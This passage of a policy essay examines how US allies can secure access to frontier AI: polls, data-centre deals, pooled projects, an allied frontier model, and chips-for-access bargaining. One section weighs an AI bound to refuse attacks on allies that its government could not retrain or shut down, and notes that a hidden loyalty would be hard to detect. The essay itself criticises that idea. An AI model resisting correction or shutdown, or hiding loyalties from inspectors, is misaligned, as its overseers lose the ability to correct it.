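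Supporters of Washington can point out that preventing a Chinese lead is worth a great deal in this calculation. Even at r = 0.6, help is beneficial before costs if more than about a fifth of the increase in America's chances comes from a lower chance of a Chinese lead. They would have a strong case if China were about to overtake the United States. But at the end of 2026 American models were ahead, and the United States had far more computing power, so additional help would probably reduce the chance of a contested world more than the chance of a Chinese lead.

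A small ally may have more to gain from improving how the leader would treat it. Raising r by 0.1 adds 8.5 points to the value of an American lead. Even if the chance of an American lead were only one in three, that increase would be worth about 2.8 points, three times what the Netherlands gains in the better of its two cases.

### What allied publics think of the two powers

Opinion surveys cannot supply r, but public opinion does affect how much allied governments can concede to either power.

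Pew interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026 (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*). It asked whether they had a favourable opinion of the United States and of China, and whether each government respects the personal freedoms of its people.

| Country | Favourable to the United States | Favourable to China | Say the US government respects freedoms | Say the Chinese government does |
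|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 50% | 11% | 61% | 6% |
| South Korea | 45% | 28% | 51% | 10% |
| Britain | 41% | 46% | 40% | 18% |
| Canada | 33% | 44% | 34% | 13% |
| Germany | 27% | 33% | 34% | 9% |
| Netherlands | 25% | 34% | 28% | 11% |
| Australia | 24% | 31% | 33% | 11% |

Canadian opinion has reversed quickly since 2023, when 57 percent of Canadians had a favourable view of the United States and 14 percent had a favourable view of China. But people in all seven countries were more likely to say that the American government respects freedoms than that the Chinese government does, so a better opinion of China doesn't seem to reflect admiration for its political system. Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) adds that people still worry about Chinese interference abroad and conflict between China and its neighbours.

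Events during the interviews probably affected the answers. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that opinion of the United States worsened in some countries as the war continued. The interviews ended a month before the shutdown of Anthropic's models, so they can't show how people reacted to it.

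The survey question closest to r was whether the United States takes the interests of countries like the respondent's into account in its foreign policy. In Germany, 23 percent said it does so a great deal or a fair amount, down from 60 percent in 2023. That doesn't mean r is 0.23 for Germany, since the share of people who hold a belief is not the probability that it is true. The share who consider the United States a reliable partner has also fallen since 2022, from 83 to 35 percent in Canada and from 85 to 57 percent in Poland.

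The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveyed 25,949 people in 21 countries in November 2025 for *How Trump is making China great again*. Respondents said whether they saw another country as an ally, a necessary partner, a rival or an adversary. Only 16 percent of EU citizens and 25 percent of Britons called the United States an ally. South Korea and Ukraine were the only countries surveyed where a majority saw China as a rival or an adversary.

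Six months later ECFR polled 19,481 people in 15 European countries. *Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports that 11 percent considered the United States an ally, about half considered it a necessary partner, and a quarter called it a rival or an adversary. Majorities in every country thought the United States would not support them if they were attacked. Only in Poland did most people favour buying more American weapons.

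Europeans' distrust of the United States has not led them to favor China as an ally. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (2026) found that 58 percent of EU citizens mistrusted the United States, but 31 percent named it as the EU's most important ally, compared with 9 percent for China.

The wording of a question can produce very different pictures of the same public. *Poll 2026* (Lyons-Jones, 2026), published by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, analyses a March survey of 2,013 Australian adults. When asked which relationship was more important to Australia, 51 percent chose China and 45 percent the United States, compared with 43 and 52 percent a year earlier. But 73 percent said the relationship with the United States was important for Australia's security, and 62 percent thought China was likely to become a military threat within 20 years. Thirty-one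 percent trusted the United States to act responsibly in the world and 28 percent trusted China, compared with 65 and 12 percent in 2022. Someone could accurately present this poll as a turn towards China or as continued support for the American alliance.

Few surveys cover AI directly. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that a median of 53 percent of people across the countries surveyed trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively, well above the medians for the United States and China.

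In a June 2026 poll, Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries which country was ahead in AI. China came out ahead in 11, according to The Next Web. Futurism reports that 40 percent of Canadians thought China was leading and 27 percent thought the United States was. Those who chose China were mistaken about models, though some may have been thinking of robots or cheap apps. A government can use such a poll to learn what its voters believe, but it needs better evidence to decide who leads.

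### Common errors

People often make the mistake of comparing the two leads only with each other. In its survey, ECFR asked which bloc, American or Chinese, respondents would prefer if their country had to choose. It also asked whether good relations with both powers were realistic, and the prevailing view in South Korea was that they were. An adviser who looked only at the forced choice would miss this. The opposite mistake is to compare an American lead only with a contested world, without asking whether that world would last.

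It is also a mistake to treat today's government as permanent. Most of the Europeans whom Kobzová and Zerka surveyed expected relations with America to improve after Trump. German opinion of America has recovered before. The share of Germans who thought Washington considered their interests ranged from 27 to 53 percent between 2002 and 2007, and was 60 percent by 2023.

But a better successor may come too late to repair the damage. Suppose a lead lasts through two presidencies, with a 0.5 chance of restraint in the first and 0.9 in the second. The average, 0.7, is above the break-even point of 0.67, but it is the right number only if the ally can recover from whatever the first president does. If one unrestrained president could do permanent damage, both have to be restrained, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. An American lead would then be a bad bet for most allies and a marginal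 one even for Japan.

It is also a mistake to treat the ability to do harm as proof of intent. Washington can end access to a hosted model in an evening, and a Chinese manufacturer could in theory stop a bus in Oslo. Anyone who concludes from this that they plan to do so is in effect setting r at 0, which makes every lead worthless.

An adviser can estimate separately how likely it is that the leader could seriously hurt this ally and how likely it is that the leader would choose to if it could. If the leader certainly could and there is a 0.4 chance that it would, r is 0.6. If the ally found other suppliers and reduced the first probability to 0.75, the chance of harm would fall to 0.3 and r would rise to 0.7, even though the leader's intentions had not changed. With the original inputs, an r of 0.7 is enough to make an American lead better than a contested world.

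## What allies can do to make a lead serve them

An ally can rarely decide which country leads in AI, but it can influence how badly the leader could hurt it and what the leader would lose by trying. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that shared values and security interests are no longer enough for the Trump administration, which also asks how a partner can help America win the AI race. An ally with spare electricity, good factories or scarce parts therefore has something to bargain with, while an ally without them has to look for partners.

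### Trading data centres for access

Anton Leicht, who studies middle powers at the Carnegie Endowment, wants allies to trade computing power for access to American AI models. American AI companies don't have enough data centres to serve their customers, and building more at home risks a political backlash. An ally would offer a company a site, electricity and fast permits, and in return the company would promise to release its models there on the same terms as in the United States. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht says a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. He thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt of capacity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, within one to two years could probably get such a deal. If the companies paid for the buildings, as he hopes, the ally would mainly have to provide electricity and land and deal with local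 opposition.

Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the American government, because officials can reopen an agreement over something unrelated. In December 2025, he says, they brought food safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. But OpenAI then went back on its plans for British data centres, citing copyright rules and energy prices, so companies aren't especially reliable partners either.

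A company also can't keep a promise if its government forbids it. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, points out that Anthropic agreed to give American agencies early access to future models as part of the settlement that ended the June 2026 cut-off. Meanwhile, officials were approving customers for OpenAI's newest model one at a time. Leicht expects that a company with expensive data centres in an allied country would lobby for an exemption. He also thinks officials would struggle to argue that a model was safe enough for every American business but too dangerous for British ones. These pressures are a reasonable defence against commercial discrimination, but they would not have helped in June, when American customers lost access too.

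Equal treatment in the open market wouldn't cover models that only selected organisations may use, such as Mythos. To get access to them, an ally would have to meet American security standards, including on its companies' ties to China. Tom Reed, the interviewer, mentions a Wired report that the June directive came partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials said had ties to China.

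Geist would put the promise of access in a treaty. In mid-2026 the United States confirmed that it would not renew its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which could lead to years of negotiation. He wants Canada to demand that its companies face the same security requirements as American ones and not be excluded because of their nationality. If Canada can't get that, he wants it to seek priority over other allies. A treaty would bind the American government, unlike a contract with Anthropic. But trade treaties usually let governments make exceptions for national security, and Washington put tariffs on Canadian steel in 2025 despite the existing agreement. Geist's fallback demand would also set allies against each other, since Japan and Britain would want the same priority.

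Leicht's *Import Imperatives* proposes remedies for several dangers that allies face when they import AI. A supplier may raise its prices, which matters less if the ally's software works with several companies' models. It may also quietly provide less computing power than it promised and blame a shortage. This is harder to deal with because nobody can stockpile AI as they can oil, but suppliers in several countries and some domestic data centres would help. In case a supplier stops service altogether, Leicht recommends secure national data centres for the most sensitive work and, as a fallback, a weaker model from a dependable ally, such as the French company Mistral's.

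In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues that the whole approach would deepen Europe's dependence. She and Leicht disagree about who would keep the profits once a European factory ran on an American model. Leicht imagines a robot factory in which the model suggests changes to a part, sensors measure the results, and the model tries again. He thinks such factories will be almost as hard to build as the models, so their owners will earn a good share of the profits. Caffarra expects the company that controls the models and computing to take most of them, as she thinks happened with cloud services. In her view, a manufacturer would give up its data at the start and then have to accept whatever terms the supplier offered when the contract ended.

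Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* replies that Europeans have done fairly well out of American software, and that Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining global manufacturing while Latin American countries that tried to replace imports lost decades. But the South Korean and Taiwanese governments also backed domestic companies until other countries needed what they made. This history supports buying foreign technology, provided the buyer also builds something of its own.

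The disagreement will be easier to judge in a few years, by checking whether a factory can change its AI supplier. If switching would stop production or mean losing years of data, Caffarra will have been right. Allies could reduce the risk now by ensuring that these contracts cover data ownership and the right to switch suppliers.

Allies can also stop selling the companies that give them bargaining power. Leicht wants governments to screen foreign purchases of industrial firms, including purchases by Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus, because the sellers may not realise how valuable their factories will become. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which Chatham House considers a major strategic loss for Britain. That judgement may be too harsh, since DeepMind might never have reached the frontier without Google's money and computers.

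### Pooling some capacities

Countries that can't afford a complete AI industry could share the most expensive parts of one, an approach Brookings calls "modular sovereignty". They would share large training runs, computing power, testing and some data, while each kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on industrial AI for places such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where a customer might refuse a Chinese-controlled system, however cheap.

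The suggested starting point is Japan's Noetra, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations. It plans two models, one that handles many kinds of data, due around fiscal year 2028, and one designed for robots, due around 2030. Competing companies could train a shared model through federated training. Each would train a copy on its own machines and send back only the changes to the model, keeping its raw data in the factory. South Korea is putting public money into several competing groups of companies. Four of their models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models.

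Europe would bring money and customers. The economist Beatrice Weder di Mauro (2026) is puzzled that people call Europe a middle power, since its economy is ten times Canada's and comparable to those of the United States and China. But its AI spending doesn't match its size. In February 2025 the EU hoped to invest €20 billion in "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. The tender it opened in July 2026 offers up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven of them, and aims to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors. Together, that €30 billion (about $35 billion) is roughly 5 percent of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026 alone.

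Governments could do more as customers. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and building work a year, according to Brookings. If they committed 1 percent of that to industrial AI from member countries, suppliers would have €20 billion a year in orders to borrow against, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. Airbus grew with the help of binding orders from its first customers. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association but no single party responsible for a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

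The whole effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions. It would still depend on other countries. Noetra needs Nvidia's chips, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that China dominates the supply of magnets and batteries for robots.

Leicht is more worried about what such projects do to governments. A national AI company that is good but never quite reaches the frontier can fail very slowly. Whenever a crisis shows that the country needs better AI, ministers can answer that the national project is working on it. They may also force officials and hospitals to use its products so that it stays in business. A government can avoid this by making the project compete for orders, but that is hard after guaranteeing it customers.

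Washington might object too. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter. Brookings points out that the draft never names China, so its wording could cover a project run by Japan, South Korea and the EU.

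An adviser should worry if the members keep announcing standards and working groups but nobody has to deliver a product by a set date. The halving of the EU's planned public funding is already a bad sign.

### An allied frontier model

An ally that needs to be certain of having the most capable AI would have to help build it. The most serious plan for this is Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), although he doubts that anyone will carry it out. He told 80,000 Hours that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years and need about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is roughly a hundred times as many chips as Noetra plans to buy, though Noetra's are a newer type.

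Leicht's plan would cost $125 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the EU's annual output. Members would pay into a common fund on the first day, with no way to get their money back. The fund would pay for a company organised like an American laboratory, with high salaries and freedom to work as it liked. Each government would appoint one person to deal with the company, so that ministers couldn't interfere directly.

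For this money the members would get a frontier model that Washington couldn't switch off. Leicht argues that a cheaper project that stayed four months behind wouldn't give them the same protection, because the leader could use those four months to pull further ahead. Staying that close also gets harder if the best models are secret. He is right about the danger of the leader pulling ahead, but allies also risk losing access to American models. In that case, a hospital could manage well enough with a model that is four months older.

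The members would still need American help to start. Nvidia would have to sell them the chips, and the members' engineers would work much more slowly without American coding agents, which write and test software. Washington could block both. It could also retaliate in other areas, for example by sharing less intelligence with Europe about the war in Ukraine. Leicht suggests that American officials might not take the project seriously enough to stop it until the chips had arrived. The alliance would then be risking $500 billion partly on the hope that Washington would react too late.

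The countries with the most to contribute are the least likely to join the project. Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia might take part, but that Britain, Japan and South Korea would hesitate to endanger their relations with the United States. Without Japan and South Korea, the project would lack some of the suppliers it would need to bargain for chips. Washington could then try to get one of the remaining members to leave by offering it data centres and an exemption from export controls.

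*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that existing and planned computing power in Europe and similar economies would probably be enough to train frontier models in the next few years. But it adds that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. Earlier attempts failed because governments gave small sums to many projects and their private investors couldn't make up the difference. Fortune (2026) reports that Mistral raised $2 billion in a September 2025 funding round led by ASML. But money alone isn't enough. Leicht notes that Meta has struggled to stay near the frontier and that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic.

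The price also rises by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to Reed (2026), who summarises Leicht's estimate. At that rate, the project priced at $500 billion in June 2026 would cost about $600 billion by December. Governments would know the project was failing if they were still arguing about where to put the data centre after the first year, or if the gap with American models was growing despite the spending.

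It might be cheaper to attract a company that already builds frontier models. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Leicht proposed in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that allies offer American developers better conditions abroad. An overseas office could give a developer some protection from its own government, but Washington could still block the transfer of the developer's best models with an export directive like the one it issued in June.

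### Sharing control of an American project

Allies might get more by joining an American project than by competing with one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied governments and companies share the costs of building frontier AI. F-35 partners belong to one of three tiers according to what they pay, and their tier affects how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how soon they get aircraft.

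Belfield compares a project shared by several governments with a private one and a purely American one. He ranks the shared project first for safety, legitimacy, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, partly because several governments would have to agree on what to do and explain the spending to their voters. He ranks it last for feasibility. The United States would have to share decisions and benefits, and more people with access would mean more chances for spies.

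Belfield's argument for why Washington would accept this has weakened since he wrote it. He expected frontier AI to cost more than companies could comfortably pay, so that the United States would welcome allies' money. American companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year without it. Allies still have parts and materials that the United States needs, but a Dutch threat to withhold chipmaking machines is weaker if the Netherlands has no good alternative to the American project. Belfield concedes that an allied project without the United States would be a poor second choice, particularly for East Asian countries that rely on American defence.

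A partner that pays into a joint programme can still lose access to it, as Turkey did with the F-35. Turkey contributed money and made hundreds of parts, but in 2019 the United States expelled it for buying a Russian air defence system and never delivered its jets. Washington had warned Turkey repeatedly, and most allies would not buy such a system. Still, a partner in an AI project should ask for protections that Turkey lacked, such as a vote on expulsions and a copy of the model on its own territory. If a draft agreement fixes what allies must pay but leaves their access to be decided case by case, the arrangement is already failing to serve them.

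### Keeping a Chinese alternative

The cheapest protection against an American cut-off is to download Chinese open-weight models, test them and keep them on domestic computers. An ally should do this before China's proposed export rules take effect. It doesn't have to threaten anyone or use the models in its armed forces. The fallback would be failing if tests showed that the copies could no longer do the work the ally's ministries needed.

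Forethought goes much further. It argues that if the United States denied Britain frontier AI, only the possibility of turning to China would give Britain any leverage. Under its plan, allies would help the United States as long as it gave them access. If it stopped, they would be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The reasoning is sound up to a point, because a country with no alternative supplier has little bargaining power.

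But the threat could cause the loss it is meant to prevent. If American officials learned that the Netherlands was discussing sales of chipmaking machines with Beijing, they might decide that no Dutch organisation could safely have their most sensitive models, and withdraw access before the Dutch had sold China anything.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ally would gain 10 points from a guarantee of access and lose 40 if it lost access. A threat is then worth making only if it is more than four times as likely to succeed as to backfire. That is hard to meet, and some allies couldn't make a believable threat anyway. Japan would strengthen the neighbour it most fears by helping China, and Portugal has little to sell that China lacks.

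In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj replies to Leicht that ASML's monopoly gave Europe almost no leverage in export-control talks and instead attracted American pressure. The United States could always escalate in another area, such as defence, finance or trade. He proposes that allies pool strengths such as Dutch machines, Korean memory and Canadian energy, and bargain together for access before anyone spends $500 billion on a model. This coalition could break up in the same way as Leicht's, but the allies would have spent much less by then.

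Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* also warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before others find new suppliers. Brookings argues that allies should let mutual dependence encourage restraint on both sides, and should not use their place in the supply chain to apply pressure at all.

Even milder plans attract attention in Washington. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for middle powers to work together more closely. Il Foglio's *America mistreats its allies, but then takes offence when they make arrangements* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, responded to the debate with a series of posts on X.

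### AI that refuses to subdue other countries

If the United States became so powerful that its allies had no bargaining power, their safety would depend on limits it had already accepted. Forethought suggests that allies demand, while they still can, that American superintelligence refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, and would give up only the ability to dominate its allies, which most Americans presumably don't want.

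The promise would be binding only if the American government couldn't retrain the system, switch it off or build another one without the same limit. Forethought admits that this would mean permanently giving AI military and political power. Allies should be wary of that too, because a system that nobody could correct would be just as dangerous to them if its developers had made a mistake.

Checking the promise would be extremely difficult. Inspectors could test a model's refusals and confirm that a particular data centre held the same model file they had tested. They couldn't easily show that the model had no hidden loyalty, or that the United States wasn't training a more obedient one elsewhere. They would also have to judge whether people and other AI systems could together overpower the model they had tested. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

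Allies could also make smaller, more practical demands. They could ask to see the written rules that govern how the American government's AI systems behave, and argue that military AI should have to obey international law. These measures would not stop a determined president, but they would make it easier for officials and courts to object to an illegal order. If Washington refused to show these rules even to Japan and Germany, which host tens of thousands of American troops, there would be little point in asking for anything stronger.

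### Asking both powers to slow down

Allies would have more time for all these plans if the United States and China developed AI more slowly. Allied diplomats can argue for a slowdown, and allied technical experts could make an agreement easier to verify. CFG's *AI preparedness* suggests that Europe develop verification methods, including systems for tracking hardware, and offer them as an international broker.

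Belfield describes how such checks might work. Each advanced chip would have an identity number in a register, and inspectors would visit data centres at random to check that the chips were where they should be. Auditors could also send a chip a coded request without warning. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for undeclared training. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was calculating. Allies in the chip supply chain could help build in these features.

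A slowdown would also delay new medicines and economic growth. If only the United States slowed, China might catch up, though perhaps not as quickly as people fear, since Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Forethought thinks Washington may refuse to pause if it believes the risk of losing control is low, and points out that a pause would only postpone superintelligence. Leicht dismisses pausing as "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*.

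Allied governments haven't pressed the United States and China very hard so far. Stanford FSI notes that debates about AI sovereignty in many middle powers focus mostly on dependence and economic control, and rarely discuss dangers such as rogue agents. Australia's experience with Medicare may change the debate there. Allies could consider the effort a failure if the two powers kept issuing statements about human control but never let an inspector into a data centre.

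### Which plans conflict, and which cannot wait

An ally can combine many of these plans, but some would conflict. A country building its own frontier model would compete with American companies for electricity, chips and engineers, while also asking those companies to help a rival. Anthropic already limits the use of Fable 5 for research on frontier models, according to Leicht. An ally would probably have to choose between a large compute-for-access deal and the $500 billion project.

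An ally that sold advanced chipmaking equipment to China could not be a member of a joint American project and would almost certainly be denied access to models like Mythos. Keeping downloaded Chinese models as a reserve is much less provocative, especially if an ally keeps them off military networks. Allies can combine shared industrial projects with nearly every other option, unless Washington decides that the projects duplicate Pax Silica.

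A less obvious conflict is between investing in American AI and asking for a slower pace. Forethought suggests that allies buy large stakes in the leading companies in return for guaranteed access. An ally whose pension funds owned those shares would lose money if the companies slowed down, so its government might be less willing to ask for a slowdown.

Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* advises allies to negotiate early because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. This applies most clearly to data centres, which companies want now and take years to build. Demands for limits on American AI also become harder to enforce as the United States needs its allies less. The EU's first gigafactories aren't due to operate until about mid-2028, and by then many European companies may find it expensive to leave the platforms they use.

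Waiting can also be useful, because in two years an adviser will know more about how Washington behaves, who the next president is and whether open-weight models are keeping up. That is a good reason not to rush into a plan that is expensive and hard to reverse, such as building a frontier model or turning to China. But an ally needn't wait to download a model, screen foreign takeovers or ask for better contract terms, since these steps are cheap and easy to reverse.

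### A chips-for-access deal

Suppose the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea agree to keep supplying American companies with chipmaking machines, materials and memory. In return, the United States promises their citizens and companies the same access to AI models that Americans have. The table shows how each government could break or suspend such a deal, with rough estimates of how quickly the other side would feel the effects.

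| Action | When the other side would feel it | Cost to the country that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington cuts off hosted models | The same day | American companies lose customers |
| South Korea stops selling memory chips to American buyers | Weeks or months, as stocks run out | Korean companies lose some of their best customers |
| The Netherlands and Japan stop selling new equipment for making chips | A year or more, as new factories fall behind schedule | Lost sales and probable American retaliation |
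| A host country cuts power to American data centres on its territory | The same day | Local users lose service and investors lose confidence |

Washington could break the deal first, perhaps without saying so. It could let companies give allied customers slower service or new models months late, and blame a chip shortage. The agreement would therefore need to define equal access in terms an auditor could measure, such as release dates, prices and the computing power available to customers in each country.

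The United States has more reason to keep the deal the longer it would take to replace the allies' supplies. In an invented example, breaking the deal gains it 3 points at once but loses it 2 points a year until it has built its own factories. If building them takes five years, it loses 10 points and does better to keep the deal. If better AI and robots cut that to one year, it loses only 2 points and does better to break it. The deal would therefore protect the allies less as American AI improved.

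The allies have less reason to break the deal first, because Washington could respond the same day. The greater danger is that one of them leaves the group. The United States could, for example, offer South Korea a permanent exemption from future cut-offs if it kept supplying memory whatever happened to the Netherlands. To prevent this, the allies could agree in advance to respond in the same way if any one of them was cut off, and put money into a common fund, with any defector losing its share. Washington would also want protection, and could insist that the three countries match its controls on sales to China and let American inspectors check where their machines went.

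Forethought discusses a drastic way to make the American promise last, which is to give allies the ability to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. It credits the idea to the AI Futures Project. An American president would be very unlikely to accept this, and it would be dangerous even if one did, because allies could mistake a technical fault for a cut-off and attack the country that defends them.

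Data centres in allied countries would provide a milder version of the same protection. If American companies served many of their own customers from Norway, South Korea and Japan, those governments could respond to a breach by cutting the power, without damaging anything. The companies would therefore be more eager to prevent a breach. As a further safeguard, the allies could ask for a copy of each model's weights in a secure data centre under their own control, so that the host country could keep using the model after a cut-off. American companies would resist because someone might steal a copy.

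The allies would need these data centres and copies in place before the United States could do without their chips. They could deliver machines and memory in stages, with each shipment depending on the previous year's access and on progress with the safeguards. American buyers might stockpile chips to get around this. With six months of memory chips in storage, they could ignore a Korean embargo for that long, while South Korean companies went without the American models they relied on.
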